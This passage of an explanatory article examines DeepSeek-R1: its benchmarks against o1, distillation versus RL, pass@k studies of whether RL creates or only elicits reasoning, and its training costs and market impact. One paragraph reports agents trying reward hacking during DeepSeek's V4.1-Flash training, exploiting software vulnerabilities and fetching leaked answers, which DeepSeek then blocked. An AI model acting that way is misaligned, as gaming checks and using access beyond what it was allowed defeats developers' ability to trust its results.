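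After even this short exposure, scores rose by more than 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and about 17 on ArenaHard, which also uses a model as judge. Some of the ArenaHard gain may reflect training for the test, because V3 had compared the response pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. Human votes are better evidence. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous models' answers, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model on 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for style. The paper calls this stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, which is odd because R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage.

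### R1 against o1

These were the main results at the time, with the December 2024 version of o1 for comparison:

| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 (%) | 75 | 80 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| LiveCodeBench, recent programming problems (%) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
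| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so DeepSeek took its scores on the standard benchmarks from official reports, and the test conditions may have differed. R1's lead on the 2024 AIME amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. R1 seems to have roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming and trailed it in science, code editing and factual recall. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each attempt takes a long time to test.

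R1 had other limits at release. It couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it might reason in English when a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese. Putting worked examples in the prompt, the technique that had started chain-of-thought prompting, consistently worsened its performance.

### Distillation or RL for a small model?

DeepSeek made the six distilled models by SFT alone, on the same 800,000 examples. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME, about three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. It scored well below GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, at 33.8% against 49.9%, so it had learned a way of doing mathematics without the broader knowledge. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.5% and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6%. The largest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 70.0%.

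To find out whether a small model could get this far without a teacher, DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point of the 32-billion-parameter distilled model:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B after RL | Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

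Distillation won on every test, and on the AIME even the 7-billion-parameter distilled model beat the larger model trained by RL. This may be because GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails, whereas a distilled model can learn from full solutions to problems it would never have solved itself. Distillation looks cheap partly because someone else has already paid to train the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more RL.

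### What other groups reproduced

Other groups began trying to reproduce R1 almost immediately. Hugging Face started Open-R1 to rebuild the whole pipeline in public, while TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was an attempt at a cheap version of R1-Zero, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025).

A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares the training choices in several competitive replications:

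| Model | Starting point | Training questions | RL algorithm | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B base | 129,000 | PPO | Accuracy |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B base | 17,000 | DAPO | Accuracy, length |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B base | 130,000 | GRPO | Accuracy |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | R1's distilled Qwen 32B | 105,000 | GRPO | Accuracy, format |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | R1's distilled Qwen 1.5B | 40,000 | GRPO | Accuracy, format |

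The variety suggests that the recipe is robust. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO, which is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that GRPO is convenient but not essential, and some groups did without a format reward. All five rewarded the outcome rather than individual steps. DeepSeek had tried scoring steps, as well as tree search, and dropped both.

The replications also qualify DeepSeek's advice to use large models. DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model had failed to improve on the AIME. But *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* reports that one outside group, which studied the biases of R1-Zero's training method, got a model of that size to 43.3%.

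However, these projects provide weaker independent confirmation than their number implies. DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 started from models that had already imitated R1, so they show only that more RL helps such a model. Many others started from Qwen2.5. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that Qwen2.5 base models follow instructions and reflect on their own work before any RL. They repeated the R1-Zero method on ten base models, including Llama and Mistral ones, and saw clearly different patterns across models.

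### How DeepSeek's recipe changed

DeepSeek still uses SFT, GRPO and distillation, but has rearranged them. For the V4 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with SFT followed by GRPO. DeepSeek then merges more than ten of these into one model by on-policy distillation, which minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL( π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ )

Here π_Eᵢ is specialist i, wᵢ is its weight, and D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the specialist's. R1's distilled models learned to imitate finished texts by their teacher. In the V4 method, the student writes its own response and learns to match the specialists' probabilities at each point in it. This method replaced a stage of RL on mixed tasks in the previous model, V3.2.

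DeepSeek also dropped reward models that output a single score. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model in training now writes an evaluation of each response against a rubric, and RL improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust, but because the same model writes and judges the responses, it may miss its own errors.

R1-Zero's reward had ignored length, but the newer models pay for long reasoning. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a model launched in September 2026, the reward includes the term

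r_length = −min( C, k(b) · ℓ / L )

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L a reference length and C the largest possible deduction. The effort level b runs from 1 to 100, and k(b) shrinks exponentially as b rises, so long reasoning costs less at high effort. Training compares attempts only with others at the same level. Users can then choose how much the model thinks without switching models.

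DeepSeek attributes essentially all of V4.1-Flash's gains from this phase of training to better tasks, and it introduced no new training algorithm. AI agents build many of these tasks from real coding sessions and public software projects. Other agents attempt them, and another checks the results for errors and loopholes. DeepSeek has kept updating the model, most recently on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026).

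Tasks like these are harder to protect from reward hacking than a mathematics problem with a known answer. During RL, DeepSeek often saw agents attempt it. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and others got leaked answers through the servers that supply software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each agent could access on its machine and over the network.

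## Did reinforcement learning create the reasoning or bring out what was already there?

GRPO reinforces only text the model has produced itself, so researchers disagree about where R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME came from. Some think V3-Base could already write the solutions and RL made it write them more often. Others think RL can build abilities the base model lacks, so the trained model solves problems the base model couldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts.

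The word "realistic" matters because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. So the dispute is about what a base model can do in a fixed number of attempts, which is usually measured by pass@k.

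### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems.

Suppose a test consists of two problems, A and B, and a base model solves each of them in 2% of its attempts. After RL, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and B never:

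| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | After RL, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks more than twenty times better. From 35 attempts on, the base model does better, because RL made A reliable but lost B. If RL had added ability, the test should reveal problems that the trained model solves and the base model fails every time.

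To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n responses to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With one correct response out of four, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

### The case that RL only brings ability out

Yue and colleagues ran this test in April 2025, mostly on models that other groups had already trained, including the SimpleRL-Zoo versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). On six sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K to the AIME, the trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.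 DAPO, one of the better-known replications of R1-Zero, was far ahead of its base model on the AIME at low k but fell behind at high k. Tests on programming and on mathematics problems with images gave similar curves.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it along the way:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
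|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Accuracy kept rising while the number of problems the model could solve at all slowly fell. On the 2024 AIME, the SimpleRL-Zoo version of the same base model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while the base model solved those 19 and four more.

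They also measured how probable the trained model's solutions are under the base model, using perplexity. This is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token, so a low value means the model predicts the text well. The base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones. But the test covered only two AIME problems, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few improbable ones that determine the outcome.

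Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. They found no such limit for distillation. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 clearly beat its base model at every k, presumably because R1's solutions contained methods that were new to the base model.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found much the same on easier problems. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right after RL. Before RL, the model got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but when it sampled its answers, it solved each within 64 attempts. Much of what the model learned from a short RL run was how to format its answer, although longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

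### Objections to the test

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. At high k, a model can therefore get credit for problems it can't solve. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the responses to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing can't explain the programming results either, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

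Still, the base model reached one of the answers that the paper prints as correct partly by luck. The problem describes a town of 900 people and asks how many residents own all four of the listed items. The model sets up the right equation, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it gets the right answer, 73.

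Another objection is that the test often leaves RL little room to show a gain. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter base model already reached 96.2% at k = 256. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a task built to avoid this problem. In their post about the work, they argue that the negative findings hold only where the base model already does well.

Yue and colleagues also state their conclusion more firmly than some of their results support. They compared six RL algorithms in short runs, and on MATH-500 all six scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256. On the new competition problems, the six scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. RL clearly fell behind the base model with longer training, but even that training lasted only 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues left open whether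 much larger runs could outperform the base model.

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, argues that they can. Liu's team trained one of R1's small distilled models for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of tasks that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed even with extensive sampling. Because the starting model had already learned from R1, this is evidence about what prolonged RL adds to a reasoning model, and weaker evidence about what RL does to a base model.

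### Training a model whose past is known

Nobody outside the company that made a base model knows exactly what it was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, which in the main experiment took between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations to solve. They then applied GRPO using problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses.

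On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL did raise pass@128 when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally. Pass@128 rose by up to 42%, both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model scored close to zero. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much easier or much harder. GRPO's formula suggests a reason, since a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail produces no learning signal.

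The base model also needed to have seen basic examples of the skill in the setting where it would be used. The researchers put the same arithmetic into a second kind of story and varied that story type's share of the pretraining data. At 0.1% or less, RL failed to transfer the skill to the new stories. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of that type had only two.

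Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that the two camps had tested different tasks. On ordinary mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, RL mostly sharpens existing abilities, but it can add new ones on tasks just beyond the model's reach. The study used tiny models and artificial problems, but its account explains why careful groups kept getting opposite results.

### Can RL combine old skills into new ones?

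Even if RL only strengthens skills a model already has, it might lead the model to combine them in new ways. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* tests this with functions that transform strings of letters. The model first learns each function separately, and RL then rewards it for predicting the result of applying one function after another. Yuan and colleagues found that the model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

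The composed tasks were essential. When Yuan and colleagues used RL on single functions only, the model got better at them but still couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately usually couldn't solve problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

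Work from 2026 largely supports this. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models to update lists, trees and other data structures. One version practised single operations, such as one insertion, and another practised sequences of them for the same number of training steps. Practising sequences improved performance on both kinds of task, but practising single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest on problems that required working along several branches and then merging the results, where the version trained on single operations soon fell to near-zero accuracy as the problems grew. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary training questions by joining them into two-part problems. With RL on these instead of the original questions, accuracy on three-part problems was 69%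 rather than 40% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and 78% rather than 58% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, got a different result. They used RL to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, and the models improved on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least an eighth of the time after training.

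They explain this with arithmetic. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a five-step problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If RL raises the rate per step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model can now sometimes solve a problem that had looked impossible, though it has only learned to take each step more reliably.

The answer also depends heavily on the choice of k. By the same arithmetic, a problem with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of being solved in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Two research groups testing the same model could therefore disagree, with one reporting that RL had created the ability and the other, allowing more attempts, reporting that it had been there all along.

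A difference in the models' weaknesses may explain the conflict with He and colleagues. Practising single steps is enough for a model that does them unreliably, but a model that does each step well and loses track of intermediate results needs practice on whole sequences.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, are more sceptical that RL teaches composition. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic problems with scrambled number names. Some problems asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. SFT taught the model to work forwards, backwards or both, and RL followed on longer problems:

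| Methods taught by SFT | Accuracy on longer problems before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 95.7 |

The model that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random, and RL quickly taught it which method suited which problems. RL never taught the other two models the method they lacked. In a separate experiment, RL taught models to go from two-part problems to longer ones only if SFT had included some two-part examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that the models in the string experiment had already learned ways to combine steps during pretraining.

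### A procedure the base model did not have

The best evidence that RL can create reasoning comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The researchers made some strings too long to finish within that limit by applying one rule after another. On the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts.

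After GRPO training with a reward that depended only on the output format and the final symbol, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, for instance turning "bae" directly into "a", and it kept using the merged steps in later problems. The pretraining data contained only single steps.

A small model might have memorised useful strings, so the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 short problems but rarely solved the longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. Every solution used at least one valid merged step. The model also applied a simplification that its training had never shown or required, and got it right on seven of nine circuits.

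With a higher token limit, the starting model might have solved the long problems the slow way, so RL may not have made any problem newly solvable in principle. But RL did combine steps the starting model already knew into a shorter method that it had practically never used. Pretraining still mattered a great deal. If the pretraining data rarely contained several simplifying steps in a row, RL produced few or no merged steps.

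### The "aha moment" reassessed

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's habit of stopping to reconsider as emerging during RL. But *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found such behaviour before any RL in V3-Base, as Zeng and colleagues did in Qwen2.5. On the problem about the town of 900 people, for example, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter base model first got a negative number of residents, wrote that there must be an error, and tried a different approach.

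How much RL improves a base model depends partly on the reasoning habits the model already has. In a 2025 paper on self-improving reasoners, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues studied four such habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. A Qwen model showed these habits before RL and improved a great deal. A Llama model of similar size mostly lacked them and improved much less, unless the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of the habits before RL.

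RL does make reflection far more common. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version that they had trained by GRPO. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, and the base model 0.3 times. They then altered the base model's output as it wrote, to see which differences accounted for the higher score on 120 AIME problems:

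| What wrote the response | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Base model, with the trained model choosing about 4% of tokens | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

In the fourth row, the trained model's most probable next token replaced the base model's wherever the two differed. These few replacements recovered about 90% of the gain, and most of the changed tokens were ordinary words unrelated to reflection. Forcing the word "Wait" made the base model worse, presumably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well. RL seems to have taught the model when to pause and what to write next.

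The same experiment confirmed that the curves cross. At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, but the mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead was statistically significant over the trained model, but not quite over the base model. RL may therefore have taught the model useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256, because RL also made its responses less varied.

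Part of the growth in response length may be a side effect of the training formula. A widely used version of GRPO divides each response's advantage by its number of tokens. In the earlier example with four right attempts out of 16, each wrong attempt had an advantage of −0.58. That comes to −0.00058 per token for a response of 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 for one of 10,000, so each token of the longer wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones. Liu and colleagues identified this bias, which can make wrong answers grow longer as training goes on. Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length.

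*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same performance trends, so the bias may affect length more than accuracy. It is unclear how much the bias contributed to R1-Zero's long responses, but it makes growing response length poor evidence of deeper thinking.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li and colleagues, found that some Qwen models improved at mathematics even when rewards were given at random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the models can't have learned that from them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe the effect as RL amplifying behaviour from pretraining. Contamination is another explanation. If Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining, training that pushed it towards its most familiar text could bring out memorised answers. Either way,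 a Qwen model's higher score on a well-known benchmark is weak evidence that RL taught it anything. Much of the early research relied on these models and benchmarks, which is a good reason to give more weight to the experiments with invented tasks.

### Kambhampati's objection

Subbarao Kambhampati, the *Nature* reviewer who warned against early conclusions about the models' inner workings, told Science News that the reward also credits dead ends. He therefore finds it "strange to train the system only on the outcome reward model" and then believe that the system has learned something about the process. He added that a fixed benchmark can't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it.

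His own description of the training is close to the view of Yue and colleagues. In his account, the base model must already be able to produce the right answer somewhere in about 15 attempts, and RL then makes that answer the most likely one. Some of V3-Base's ability to produce right answers may come from other companies' models, because DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its training data could have included those models' outputs.

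The string-rewriting experiment answers part of the objection. A program could check every step, and rewarding only the outcome taught the model to prefer valid steps to invalid ones. Fine-tuning on successful attempts worked less well because the model copied their invalid steps too, whereas GRPO also trains on failed attempts. But this is evidence only about the written steps, so Kambhampati's doubt about the computation behind them remains.

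### Hidden ability in existing models

If RL mainly brings out existing ability, downloadable base models are more capable than they appear, and anyone who can afford a modest RL run could use that ability. Testing such a model with one attempt per problem would badly underestimate it. The 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues trained solved 10% of new problems at one attempt before RL and 28% after 450 steps, but the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. RL had therefore turned less than a third of the hidden ability into reliable performance. If a program can check the answers, people can use the rest without any training by sampling until an answer passes, but it is much less useful when nobody can pick out the one good answer among 256.

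If RL builds new abilities, even thousands of attempts by the base model won't show what the model will be able to do after training. Developers would have to test again during and after RL, and the choice of training tasks would matter as much as the choice of base model.

The experiments of 2026 partly support both answers. Short RL runs on familiar mathematics mostly make the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. When tasks are slightly too hard for the model and require it to combine steps, RL can produce methods that the base model practically never uses, provided it already has the component skills. The largest RL runs of 2026 are probably closer to the second case, since developers now put great effort into building harder tasks, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash. But the pass@k comparisons described here stop at 32 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of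 R1-Zero's size, so any conclusion about the largest models is an extrapolation.

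## How cheap was R1, and why did share prices fall?

The figure of about $5.6 million that circulated in January 2025 was the cost of a training run that produced V3, the model family behind R1. DeepSeek had published that figure in December 2024. It gave no figure for R1 itself until September 2025, when it said that turning V3-Base into R1 had cost $294,000. Both figures are plausible, but they leave out most of what DeepSeek spent, and many investors drew the wrong conclusion from the first one.

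### The V3 training run

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. These are graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with US limits on exports to China. It computes as fast as the better-known H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Each trillion tokens of training text took about 180,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), so the full 14.8 trillion took about 2.66 million. Later stages of training brought the total to 2.788 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* multiplies this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

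2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The result is an estimate of what renting the chips for that long would cost. DeepSeek didn't pay that sum, since the company describes the cluster as its own.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, checked the figure in early 2025. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token:

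6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H800 can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 2.66 million GPU-hours could have provided about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek therefore needed only 23% of its chips' theoretical capacity. Epoch AI called this unspectacular and thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that training would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's figure for the amount of training text, which outsiders can't verify.

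### The $294,000 for R1

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to rebuild the second figure:

| Stage | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The paper gives the number of chips as "64*8", and some reports omitted the multiplication sign. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover*, for example, gives 648 chips. With 648 chips, the total would be about 185,000 GPU-hours and $370,000, which doesn't match the paper's table. The paper also describes R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days", although four days is 96 hours.

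R1's training thus took about 5% as much chip time as V3's. Training both cost about $5.9 million, so the V3 price that people attached to R1 in January was close to the right total, even though it covered only V3.

Epoch AI had estimated that the RL cost about $1 million, about five times the actual cost. DeepSeek had not yet said how many responses R1-Zero generated, so Epoch AI borrowed settings from an earlier DeepSeek paper, which implied about 520 million. The real number was about 5.3 million, a hundredth of that. Each response therefore cost about four cents, some 20 times what Epoch AI had assumed. Longer responses may explain part of the difference, but RL probably also used the chips much less efficiently than pretraining did.

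Another Chinese company's figures make the $294,000 easier to believe. MiniMax trained M1, a reasoning model of similar design, with RL for three weeks on 512 H800s at a cost of $530,000, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

### What the figures leave out

The V3 report states that its figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The R1 figure excludes preparatory work on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, and has no entry for the six distilled models. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or the cost of serving users. The $2 rental price covers part of the hardware's cost, but only for the hours of the listed runs.

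Outsiders have tried to estimate the rest. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in a newsletter on AI research, estimated that V3's pretraining experiments used two to four times as much computation as the reported run. At the same rental price, that would cost another $11 million to $22 million. The estimate is based on laboratories' common practice of testing ideas on thousands of small models before they risk a large run. The article also estimated that DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year, based on the likely size of its chip fleet, its electricity and its large team. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors.

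The largest estimates come from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H100. Their detailed calculations are available only to paying clients, so the public can't check them. DeepSeek shared the chips with its owner, High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading, so the $1.6 billion covers two businesses and is a poor guide to the cost of one model.

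Better evidence on the hidden share of research came in 2026, when two other Chinese AI companies went public and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models had cost to train:

| Company | Spending on computation for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
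|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, final runs costing $5.9 million would imply that all the computation behind them cost between $26 million and $61 million. This is a rough extrapolation from three companies, with wide margins of error, but it is probably the most useful answer to what R1 cost to develop. A competitor that already knew what worked could develop a similar model for less.

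The most misleading comparisons in January 2025 compared the cost of a single DeepSeek training run with American companies' whole budgets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure, V3 was several times cheaper than a leading American model, not hundreds of times. The gap with Meta was wider. Its Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3, yet V3 scored better on many tests.

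### From the release to the fall

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday, 20 January 2025. AI researchers noticed immediately, but share prices hardly reacted. By Friday, 24 January, adoption figures and outside analyses were spreading. On the morning of Monday, 27 January, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, as OPB's *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025) reported.

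Nvidia's shares were down more than 13% by late morning that day and closed about 17% lower. The company, which had been worth about $3.5 trillion, lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). An index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1%. Fortune (2025) reported losses of more than 19% at the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% at the manufacturer TSMC and nearly 8% at ASML, which makes the machines that TSMC uses, though some of these may be the day's lows rather than closing figures. Oracle, a main investor in the newly announced $500 billion Stargate data centre project, also fell.

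Investors seem to have feared most for companies that supply data centres, whose shares fell the most. These included chip companies and some power companies, which fell even further than Nvidia because investors had expected AI to need a great deal of electricity. The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost just over 3%, while Meta, which buys huge numbers of chips and gives its own models away, rose, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025). Some Chinese AI shares also rose.

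By the next day, Wall Street analysts were calling the reaction "overdone", Confino (2025) reported in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*. The Nasdaq 100, which tracks the exchange's largest non-financial companies, made up its losses within days, according to Sherwood News. Nvidia had more to recover, because after falling 17% its shares had to rise by about 20% to return to their previous price.

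### Why it took a week, or a month

The $5.6 million figure had been public since 26 December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 and its technical report. If cheap training was bad news for Nvidia, investors could have acted on it a month before share prices fell. Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting as engineering.

Part of the explanation is that V3 came out during the Christmas holiday and competed with older models. Patel and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, the usual comparison, dated from May 2024. R1, however, matched o1, which OpenAI had announced only four months earlier and many people regarded as the most advanced model available. A cheap model of the newest kind looked like a threat, even though low prices for last year's performance are normal in this industry.

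The app also let people who don't read technical reports judge R1 for themselves. It was free and showed the model's chain of thought, which OpenAI hid in its own models. Amodei suspected that showing it was one of the main reasons for the attention R1 received, but stressed that this was an interface choice unrelated to the model's quality. Patel and colleagues note that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1 and received "none of the hype".

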